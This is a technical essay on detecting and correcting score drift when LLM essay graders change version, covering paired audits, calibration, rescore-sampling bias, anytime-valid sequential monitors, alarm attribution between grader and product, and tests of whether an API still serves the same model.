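Sunkavalli ran the largest test of this design on essays, a preregistered audit of 12 graders from four providers, and reported it in an August 2026 preprint. The 2,377 essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English school essays. Each grader scored every essay at least three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which scored only the Portuguese essays because it became unavailable before the English round. The project took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

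Five pairs of graders were successive versions or generations from one provider. Sunkavalli measured their shifts on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The last column concerns quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
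|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, even after correction for testing several pairs. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. The choice of agreement measure matters, though. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the plain correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while the average score fell by 133 points. Correlation ignores any constant added to every score, so an operator who monitored only the correlation would have seen a small improvement.

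Sunkavalli also tested how few essays a monitor needs. Resampling from the audit's data showed that a monitor using 20 essays scored by both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4% to 6%. The 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays, with which the monitor detected it 99% of the time. The standard deviation of the score differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five pairs, so an operator should estimate it for the versions being compared instead of using a figure from another pair. A monitor based on agreement was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected even the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it could not measure the size or direction of a shift.

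These figures assume three calls per essay for each version. Repeated scores for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points on average. If the differences between three-call averages have a standard deviation of 70, using single calls would raise that standard deviation to about 86, and the operator would need 29 essays instead of 19 to detect a 45-point shift. That would still take only 58 calls instead of 114, so scoring more essays once each is more efficient unless people have to label every essay.

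The audit included what Sunkavalli calls identity canaries, 12 essays set aside for every grader to score at temperature 0 at the beginning, middle and end of data collection. The canaries showed that the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4, because all 12 requests to it were refused. An ordinary error log would have shown that too, so the episode does not show how well canaries detect a silent change in scoring.

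One hosting platform served the graders, under names that the provider could reassign, so the shifts may reflect changes in the serving system as well as in the models. The preregistration covered the version comparisons, but Sunkavalli designed the tests of the 20-essay monitor and of calibration afterwards.

### What calibration leaves uncorrected

Calibration can convert a new version's scores to the old version's scale, which keeps the trend comparable but preserves the old version's errors. It can also convert each version's scores to a human scale, which requires human labels but doesn't require the old version to still be running. Sunkavalli tested three ways of converting scores to a human scale.

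An offset adds the same number of points to every score. Linear equating also stretches or squeezes the scale so that the scores have the same spread as the human scores. Equipercentile mapping matches ranks, so that a score at the grader's 30th percentile becomes the score at the human 30th percentile. The table gives results with 100 human-scored anchors. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between grader and human scores on other essays, averaged over the graders. The last two columns show shares of all essays for Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600.

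| Calibration | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few anchors, since an offset from only 10 cut the typical error to 167. Equipercentile mapping did worst because it estimates a whole curve from 100 essays and so fits the noise in them. No method brought the error close to zero, and Nova Lite still put about a quarter of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

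Adding a fixed offset to a grader's scores removes only its average error. The square of the typical error equals the square of the average error plus the square of the error that remains. Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and was 189 points too strict on average, so a perfect offset would leave an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Llama 3.3 had a typical error of 183 points but was only 30 points too lenient on average, so a perfect offset would leave about 181. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the twelve graders, would become the closest to the human scores, and Llama 3.3, the only lenient one, would become the furthest from them. An operator who chooses a grader by its uncalibrated error may reject the one that calibration would improve most.

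Offsets work much better for averages. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would produce a false decline of 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if the essays had not changed. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the expected decline to 0.1 points, and 95% of individual calibrations were within 13 points of the right answer.

A single offset also fails when a grader's severity depends on the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the fifth that people had rated lowest, and 216 points below it for the top fifth. These figures exaggerate the effect, since some essays are in the bottom fifth because a human scorer underrated them, and almost any second score would be higher. The English essays had two human scores each, so Sunkavalli could sort them by one and compare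 the graders with the other. In two of the four sets of essays, the gap between weak and strong essays was then smaller in the graders' scores than in the human scores. The effect disappeared in one of the other sets and reversed in the other.

An offset also may not transfer to a new marking scheme. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed the graders' severity on the same essays by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations.

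### Trend scoring and the rescore trap

Testing agencies that reuse a written question in a later year have the same problem with human scorers. They use trend scoring, in which the later scorers rescore a sample of the earlier answers. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes the usual correction. The agency rescores a representative sample, treats the difference between the sample's original and new average scores as drift, and adjusts the later scores by that amount.

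The sample needs to be representative, because a balanced sample, with equal numbers of answers at each old score, can show drift where there is none. Agencies often prefer a balanced sample because a random one may contain too few answers with a rare score to check how people now award it.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 papers deserve a pass, and scorers give the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the paper deserves to pass. They pass 180 of the 200 deserving papers and pass 80 of the other 800 by mistake. Equally accurate scorers then score all the papers again, with mistakes independent of the earlier ones.

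| First verdict | Papers | Deserve a pass | Pass the second time | Second pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 260 | 180 | 170 | 65% |
| Fail | 740 | 20 | 90 | 12% |
| All papers | 1,000 | 200 | 260 | 26% |

The overall pass rate is 26% both times. But suppose the agency rescores 100 old passes and 100 old fails. The old pass rate in this sample is 50% by construction, and the new one is the average of 65% and 12%, or about 39%. The scorers appear 11 points stricter even though their scoring hasn't changed, because many of the old passes were lucky and their luck doesn't carry over to the second scoring. A paired t-test on these 200 papers would give a *t* of about −3.4, which most analysts would take as clear evidence of drift.

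The false shift depends on the share of old passes in the sample:

| Share of old passes in the sample | New pass rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | more lenient |
| 26% | 26% | none |
| 50% | 39% | stricter |
| 90% | 60% | much stricter |

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed by direct calculation that the sampling plan can distort both the t-test and the rate of exact agreement. This distortion can also hide real drift. If the new scorers in the example were lenient enough to pass half of the balanced sample, the agency would conclude that nothing had changed.

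McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give the algebra for unchanged scoring. For pass/fail scores, it simplifies to

expected new pass rate = *f* + κ × (*h* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of passes among all papers, *h* is the share of old passes in the sample, and κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two scorings under the old regime agree beyond chance. In the example, κ is 0.53, so the formula gives 0.26 + 0.53 × 0.24, or 39%. The false shift disappears if *h* equals *f*, as in a proportional sample, or if κ is 1, meaning the old scorers always repeat their verdicts.

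Kappa also depends on the sample, so replacing the averages with it doesn't solve the problem. In one of McClellan and colleagues' examples, kappa was 0.50 in the original scoring but 0.41 in a sample with extra passes, even though the scoring was the same.

A sound alternative is to compare papers that started with the same score. In the example, the agency would check how often a second scorer in the first year passed the old passes and the old fails, then compare those rates with the later scorers' rates. If the later scorers also pass 65% of the old passes and 12% of the old fails, there is no sign of drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) tested this conditional method in a large simulation. The ordinary paired test raised far too many false alarms on balanced samples, while the conditional method's false alarm rate averaged about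 2% or less under every sampling plan. The method requires a second set of scores from the first year.

### When AI anchor sets meet the trap

Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when an agency compares one scoring engine with another, including a revised version of the same engine. An operator runs into these issues by picking anchors according to the old grader's stored scores and then comparing those scores with fresh ones from the new grader. Obvious examples are a set with ten items at each score and a collection of last quarter's worst failures, which will tend to look better on any second scoring.

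Sunkavalli avoided this by sampling essays by human score and having both versions score all of them. An operator who has already picked anchors by the old grader's scores can discard those scores and run the old grader on the anchors again. If the old grader is as noisy as the scorers in the example, its pass rate on the balanced sample in the new run is also 39%, and the false shift disappears.

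Fresh scores from the old grader don't help, however, if it repeats the same quirks each time it scores an item. Suppose the old grader always gives the same verdict on the same item, so it passes 50% of the balanced anchors every time. The new grader passes 65% of the items the old one passed and 12% of those it failed. The pass rate on those anchors really does fall, from 50% to 39%. But on live traffic, where the old grader passed 26%, the new one also passes 26% (0.26 × 65% + 0.74 × 12%), because about as many items change from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

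Reweighting gives the right average in both cases. The operator weights the results so that old passes count for 26% of the total and old fails for 74%, as they do in live traffic. Donoghue and colleagues caution that this corrects the expected value but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests work. The operator has to calculate the standard error with a formula for stratified samples, which adds up the uncertainty in each score group. The new grader also has to score enough items in every group that is common in live traffic.

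### Prime numbers and one-sided anchors

An anchor set can also mislead if every item in it has the same right answer. A well-known example comes from a 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had become worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions whether various numbers were prime. This task resembles grading because GPT-4 had to read each item and answer yes or no.

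The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 numbers were prime. In a reply titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version had nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version had nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, all the models were about equally bad at the task, and only the default guess had changed.

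Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their published breakdown makes it possible to check both sides. The March version was right on 97.6% of primes and 70.4% of composites, and the June version on 2.4% and 99.8%. (The paper's text gives 99.7% as the share of all numbers that the June version called composite, but the two figures it adds together make 98.7%.) Weighting these rates by the share of primes in the test gives very different pictures of the same change:

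| Numbers tested | Share of primes | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes | 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 73% | 89% |
| Composites only | 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% |

On a random sample of whole numbers from the study's range, the June version would have looked *better*, merely because most numbers are composite.

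The breakdown does not support the claim that the two versions were equally bad, at least on this mix of composites. The March version called 98% of primes prime but only 29% of composites, while the June version called so few of either prime (2.4% of primes and 0.2% of composites) that its answers gave almost no help in telling them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor got a different result partly because they excluded composites with a factor below 30, which removes about 95% of the composites in the range. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model could come close to the March version's 70% accuracy on composites by checking only the last digit.

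Both sides cite the March version's answer about 19,997 as evidence. The model listed the primes it would need to divide by and concluded that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model never did the divisions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did raise the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version ignored the same request and answered in one word, so the request made no difference to its accuracy. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point that a change in behavior need not mean a loss of ability, since another prompt might still have brought the ability out.

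An anchor set needs both items that should pass and items that should fail, with the two rates reported separately. With primes alone, a model that had lost all ability would look the same as one that had merely become more cautious.

In the study's coding test, too, a change in formatting looked like a change in ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. An operator who scores anchors through an unchanged parser should therefore read some raw replies before concluding that the model's judgment has changed.

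### Anchors that leak

An anchor set stops working if a new version of the grader has learned the human scores for it. For example, if the anchors and their scores are on a public website and the provider trains the next version on them, that version may reproduce those scores while grading live items quite differently. Operators can cause a milder form of the problem by adjusting the prompt until the grader does well on the anchors.

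Memorization can have a large effect on coding test scores. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) cited a benchmark on which GPT-4 solved every problem published before 5 September 2021 and none of the later ones. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had memorized the earlier solutions.

Because the English essays had been public since 2012, Sunkavalli checked whether the graders had already seen them. The test gave each available grader the first 150 words of an essay and measured how closely its continuation matched the real one. For comparison, it used newly generated essays that no grader could have seen. None of the 22 combinations of grader and essay collection looked suspicious. But as Sunkavalli acknowledges, this is a weak test. A model may have learned something from an essay it can't recite, and the test did not look for memorized scores.

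A better safeguard is to keep the anchors private and regularly add a few new ones. If both versions of the grader score the old and new anchors, the operator can compare the two shifts. Suppose the two versions score the old anchors the same, but the new version scores the new anchors 30 points lower. Either a leak or a difference in the kinds of items could explain that. The operator can make the second explanation less likely by choosing new anchors that match the old ones in topic, length and quality.

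### Graders that no longer run

The paired design needs scores from the old version, and providers withdraw old versions. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its dated snapshots available for only a few months. Sunkavalli could compare Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 on Portuguese essays because Sonnet 4 had finished scoring them before the provider withdrew access, but could no longer make the English comparison.

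Once a grader is withdrawn, only its stored scores remain. They are enough for a fair comparison if they cover a random sample of items and the operator saved the exact prompt and settings. If the anchors came from a list sorted by score, the rescore trap applies, and the operator can't rerun the old grader to avoid it. While the current grader is still available, an operator should have it score a random set of items at least twice. The repeat scores show how much its scoring of the same item varies, and they make Donoghue and Sgammato's conditional comparison possible later.

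If no such scores exist, the operator can use old human labels instead, provided that people labeled some items the old grader had scored in normal use. The operator can then compare how far each grader's scores differ, on average, from the labels on those items. This works only if the items were a fair sample. An operator who kept human labels only for disputed cases would be measuring the difference on the items where the old grader was most likely to be wrong. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the operator can still run the old grader, although a change in the serving software may move the scores slightly.

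### When the human standard moves

Human labels can go out of date as well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study of people building automatic checks for chatbot outputs. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading helped them see what they cared about, and they revised the criteria. The paper calls this "criteria drift". Because of it, the first labels in an anchor set may follow a different standard from the last ones, even if one person wrote them all in a single afternoon.

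Suppose people originally passed 60% of the anchors. The old grader also passes 60%, and the new one passes 52%. The new grader is 8 percentage points stricter than the old one, regardless of how people would grade the anchors today. But if people today would also pass only 52%, the new grader matches their current standard on average, and calibrating it back to 60% would make its scores worse.

To find out, the operator can ask people to relabel a random sample of the anchors without seeing the old labels. This is trend scoring applied to the human standard, so the rescore trap exists here too. If the operator instead picks equal numbers of old passes and old fails, people may appear to have become stricter when they have only been inconsistent.

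Testing agencies put more effort into keeping the standard fixed. According to the Center for Assessment, they commonly mix answers that experts have already scored into each scorer's work, and they retrain or dismiss scorers who stray too far from the experts. These checks can keep scoring stable for years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's own summary of research published in 2019, describes small drifts in essay scoring towards both severity and leniency. Their cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Those scorers worked to a fixed marking scheme, but a team that is still deciding what a good chatbot answer looks like may have sound reasons to change its standard. If it does, it should relabel the anchors, record the date, and have the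 grader rescore older items under the new criteria before comparing results across that date.

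## Monitoring continuously and attributing an alarm

A single paired comparison suits a version change that the operator knows about. To catch unannounced changes, an operator can rescore a few anchors every day and set an alarm for when their scores shift. Repeating an ordinary significance test on the same stream of data produces too many false alarms.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

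A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a team tests a fresh sample of scores every week for a year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

The error grows more slowly if each test uses all the data collected so far, because successive tests then share most of their data. A table in the 1978 paper *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level:

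| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

With no limit on the number of tests, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100%. The gap between the observed average and the true one, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data arrive and eventually passes 1.96, the usual limit for a 5% test. A team that acts on the first crossing will therefore eventually act even if nothing has changed.

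A stricter limit solves the problem if the team knows how many times it will look, but continuous monitoring has no planned last look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten tests, each at the 1.07% level, have an overall error of 5%.

An **anytime-valid** test limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, however often the operator looks and whenever they stop. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh developed such tests in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) for companies that watch live experiments on their websites. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), an ordinary 5% test applied at just five points in a series of 200 fair coin flips wrongly concluded that the coin was unfair 16.5% of the time. An anytime-valid test made that mistake 3.1% of the time, even though it could reject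 after any flip.

### Testing by betting

One way to build an anytime-valid test is to treat it as a betting game. The operator starts with an imaginary dollar and, before the grader rescores each anchor, stakes part of it on the grader having become stricter. The payoffs are set so that, if the grader hasn't changed, the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set to go off at 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of ever going off when the grader hasn't changed. Statisticians call the running wealth an **e-process**.

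Li bets on the gap between the grader's score and the human label. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for a rescored anchor is

*g* = (score − human label + 1) / 2

It is 0.5 if the grader agrees with the label and lower if the grader is stricter. The baseline *q* is the original grader's average gap over all the anchors. After *n* rescored anchors, the wealth is

*W* = (1 + λ₁(*q* − *g*₁)) × (1 + λ₂(*q* − *g*₂)) × … × (1 + λₙ(*q* − *g*ₙ))

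The operator must fix each stake λ before seeing the score. A second process uses *g* − *q* instead, which is a bet that the grader has become more lenient.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the stake is 1. An anchor that scores 0.2 below its label has a gap of 0.4 and multiplies the wealth by 1.1, while one that scores 0.2 above multiplies it by 0.9. If the two alternate, as they might with an unchanged grader, each pair multiplies the wealth by 0.99, so it slowly shrinks. If low scores become more common, the wealth grows.

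Li sets each stake by dividing the average past departure from the baseline by the average squared departure, so stakes are larger when departures are consistent than when they are noisy. Ten processes run at once, one for each direction on each of five marking criteria. Li allows a 10% chance that any of them ever gives a false alarm, so each gets 1% and has to reach a wealth of 100 to raise an alarm.

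Small shifts take a long time to detect. Suppose gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the grader becomes 0.1 stricter, which lowers the average gap by 0.05. With the best stake, the logarithm of the wealth grows by roughly 0.05² ÷ (2 × 0.0425), or 0.029, per anchor, so the wealth takes about 160 anchors to reach 100. A shift half as large would take almost four times as many.

### Two monitors and a guard window

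An alarm on live scores doesn't show whether the grader or the product changed. Li's June 2026 preprint combines two monitors to distinguish these cases.

The main monitor follows live items. A cheap grader scores every item, and a strong, more expensive grader scores a random sample (30% of items in the main experiments). The monitor uses the sample to correct the cheap grader's scores. If the cheap grader averages 0.80 on all items but scores 0.10 higher than the strong grader on the sampled ones, the corrected average is 0.70. A separate betting process for each combination of criterion and topic tests whether the corrected average has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. A version that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them.

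The anchor monitor runs alongside the main monitor. After every fifth live item, the strong grader rescores one anchor chosen at random from a set of 200. Only changes in the strong grader matter here, because the main monitor relies on its scores.

The verdict depends on which alarms go off and when. The guard window, *W*, is the number of items for which the operator waits after a main alarm before blaming the system:

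| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| Anchor alarm, with no main alarm or no more than *W* items after it | Grader |
| Main alarm, with no anchor alarm or one more than *W* items later | System |

Suppose *W* is 300 and the main alarm goes off at item 700. If an anchor alarm follows at item 900, the verdict is "grader". If none has come by item 1,000, the verdict is "system".

The rule also returns "grader" if both the grader and the system have changed and both alarms go off within the window. Li reasons that the main monitor relies on the strong grader's scores, so its alarm means little once that grader has changed. A result of "grader" therefore doesn't show that the product is healthy. After restoring or recalibrating the grader, an operator needs to rescore recent live items before ruling out a real decline.

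### What an anchor alarm shows

The gap on an anchor depends only on the item, its stored label and the current grader, so a shift too large to be chance must come from the grader. Li proves that when only the system changes, the probability of a wrong "grader" verdict is at most the 10% allowed for the anchor monitor, however wide the guard window is.

The proof assumes that an unchanged grader's gaps average exactly the baseline. This holds by construction in Li's experiments, which replay one stored score per item for each version of the grader. A live grader's scores vary from run to run, so a baseline from a single pass over the anchors contains some error. If repeated scores of the same anchor have a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error with 200 anchors is 0.1 ÷ √200, or about 0.007 points. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, an error of that size would make an unchanged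 grader set off the alarm after around 30,000 rescored anchors. This hardly matters in a short experiment, but it is a problem for a monitor that runs for years. Averaging several passes reduces the error, and a tolerance for very small shifts, like the 0.05 in the main monitor, would keep the remaining error from setting off the alarm.

The anchors also have to be isolated from the product. If the grader looks things up in the live catalog, a catalog change can shift the anchor scores even when the grader hasn't changed. Attributing an alarm to the grader also doesn't rule out a change in the chatbot, because one update can change both if they run on the same model.

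The opposite inference, that the grader is unchanged because the anchors raised no alarm, is weaker. Li's anchor monitor tracks only average gaps, so a new grader version could rank the items differently without triggering an alarm. The monitor also pools the topics, which dilutes a change confined to one of them, and it can't detect a loss of validity. The reliability of a "system" verdict therefore depends on the anchors' ability to detect a grader change in time. In the conclusion, Li describes a guarantee that the method will blame the system for a grader change no more often than the chosen error rate, but the proofs establish that limit only for the opposite mistake, blaming the grader for a system change.

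Even a correct "system" verdict means only that live scores on some topic fell for a reason other than the grader. Harder questions within the topic could lower those scores without any decline in the product.

### The race between the two alarms

When a grader becomes stricter, its scores fall on both live items and anchors. The lower live scores can set off the main monitor's alarm, which is meant to detect a decline in the product. If that alarm goes off more than *W* items before the anchor alarm, the verdict is "system" even though the product is unchanged.

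Li tested how often this happens on two datasets, one of 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated on five criteria and one of 1,498 summaries rated on four. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the original strong grader. Li changed it in one of three ways, by replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, giving it a stricter prompt, or lowering its scores by 0.25 and adding noise.

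Replacing the grader with Gemini 3.5 Flash simulates a silent version change, although the new model belongs to a different tier. The replacement raised the average score on most criteria, by at most 0.072. The anchor monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically about 500 items after it occurred. The other ten summary runs ended with no alarm.

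The method did not attribute an alarm to the system in any of those runs, but this is weak evidence that it can attribute alarms correctly. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient grader can hardly set it off. A more lenient grader can also hide a real decline in the system by giving higher scores.

The stricter prompt is a better test because it does push the main monitor towards a false alarm. The table counts wrong "system" verdicts across 120 runs per dataset. The grader changed in every run, and the system also changed in half of them.

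| Grader change | Anchors | Guard window | Wrong verdicts, chatbot answers | Wrong verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 29 | 5 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 150 | 18 | 1 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial shift | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 0 | 6 |
| Artificial shift | 50, one every 20 items | 50 | 98 | 112 |

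With the widest window, the method gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries. (The abstract gives 240 of 240 for the summaries, but the paper's results table covers 120 runs.) The stricter prompt lowered scores more on the summaries, so the anchors reacted sooner, after a median of 205 items compared with 370 for the chatbot answers. In 53 of the 110 chatbot runs, the system had also declined, so the operator would have received a correct warning about the grader but no warning about the system.

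The last row shows that with too few anchors, the method usually attributed the change to the system when only the grader had changed. It did so in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. Li credits the improvement with 200 anchors to both the larger set and the faster schedule, but most of it probably comes from the schedule. If the grader rescores one anchor every 20 items, it rescores only 45 in the 900 items after the change, however many are in the set. A larger set mainly helps the anchors represent live traffic.

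Giving the main monitor a larger sample can make attribution worse. With 200 anchors, the stricter prompt and a window of 50, the share of grader changes blamed on the system rose from 7% to 33% as the strong grader's sample of live items grew from 10% to 30%. The larger sample made the main monitor react faster to the changed grader, while the anchors reacted no faster than before. Li therefore recommends choosing the main monitor first, then adding enough anchors to detect a grader change before it does, and then widening the guard window. A wider window has little downside except a delay before the operator can blame the system.

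The main monitor also missed many real declines. When only the system changed, the method correctly attributed the change to the system in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries. It wrongly attributed the change to the grader in two runs on each dataset, within the 10% allowance. For some criteria, such as verbosity, it almost never detected a decline, so a verdict of "none" is weak evidence that the system has not declined.

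Li also ran an ordinary 5% significance test on the same anchor scores, repeating it on a rolling window of recent scores after every new one. When nothing had changed, the test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams of chatbot answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. Li calls this test the industry default but cites no survey of company practice. Li also tried a stronger method, Page–Hinkley, a classical test that accumulates departures from the usual average. Tuned on 60 unchanged streams, it kept false alarms to 8% or less, but it caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on the chatbot answers and 40% on the summaries.

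The 60 runs in each condition reuse the same stored scores, so detecting the change in all 60 shows that the method reliably catches that one replacement, but not how well it would catch others. The change also came early in every run. If the stake depends on the average of all past gaps, as Li's formula suggests, a long quiet period would dilute that average and slow the response to a later change. Restarting the process periodically would help, although each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

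In the main configuration, grading costs about 64% as much as having the strong grader score every item, and up to 71% with the widest window on the chatbot answers. These figures exclude the cost of labeling the anchors. A cheaper setup, at 21% of the strong grader's cost, missed most declines in the product.

### Has the model behind the name changed?

Another kind of test checks whether an API still serves the same model, without anchors or labels. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to two services, or to one service on two dates, and tests whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution.

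*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the replies from models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on two sets of questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

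Comparing whole replies every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues' test needs only the first fragment of each reply. They estimated that running it hourly at the price of GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. Their test was also more sensitive. In trials on deliberately altered models, it gave an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the 2024 test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities their test compares.

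*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* removes that requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. Suppose a model at temperature 0 begins half its replies to such a prompt with "The" and half with "It". A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that every reply begins with "The". Three replies from an unchanged model would all begin with the same word 25% of the time, but the chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

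The researchers used this method to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) proposes another low-cost test, for relays that stand between users and a model.

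A model can change without giving different scores. Border inputs are useful because the model's top two outputs are almost equally likely, but for most essays one score may be much more likely than the others. Suppose a grader gives an essay a 4 with probability 90% and a 3 with probability 10%, and an update changes these to 85% and 15%. At temperature 0 the essay still gets a 4. Scores change only for items near a tie, and increases on some can offset decreases on others. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect a single step of further training, which may have no visible effect on grades. One change they flagged was probably a superficial change in how the service converts text fragments into words.

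Conversely, a test that sends only the letter "x" would miss an edit to the marking prompt.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) comes closer to what a grader's operator needs to know. Its test runs each prompt through two versions of a model, scores both outputs for some behavior, and uses a betting method to check whether the two sets of scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The test can therefore ignore a model change that barely affects the scores, but both versions must be available.

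An operator can still use a cheap identity test to decide when to investigate more fully, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for theirs. For a grader, that could mean rescoring all 200 anchors at once instead of spreading them over 1,000 live items, as Li's schedule would. The identity test needs a strict threshold, because an hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false flags a year. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced about 0.86 flags a year per endpoint, a rate at which an operator would rescore the full anchor set slightly less than once a year.

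## Adjusting for the mix of inputs

Rescoring requires old items and a grader that can still score them. Some operators have only stored scores and a record of what kind of item each score belongs to. They don't have two scores for any one item, but they can compare earlier and later scores within each kind, such as easy questions or hard ones, and then average the differences over one stated input mix.

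In the earlier example of a chatbot whose pass rate fell from 60% to 52%, either the mix or the pass rates could explain the whole fall. Suppose now that both change between September and October:

| | Easy / hard share | Pass rate, easy | Pass rate, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 50 / 50 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| October | 30 / 70 | 90% | 30% | 48% |

**Direct standardization** applies both months' pass rates to the same mix. On October's mix, September's pass rates would give 52%, as in the earlier example, and October's give 48%. The response effect, the part of the fall due to the pass rates, is therefore −4 points. The composition effect, the part due to the mix, is the remaining −8 points, from 60% to 52%.

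The operator could equally use September's mix. With that mix, October's pass rates give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, the same as September's average. The response effect is now 0, and the composition effect is −12 percentage points.

Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The −4 compares the two sets of pass rates on the questions that users ask now, and the 0 compares them on the questions that users used to ask. "How much did the grader change?" has no single answer until the operator names a mix:

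| Mix (easy / hard) | At September's pass rates | At October's pass rates | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| 50 / 50 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 40 / 60 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| 30 / 70 | 52% | 48% | −4 |
| 0 / 100 | 40% | 30% | −10 |

The average change in the 50/50 row is zero because the pass rate rose by 10 points on easy questions and fell by 10 on hard ones. An operator should report the change for each question type alongside any average.

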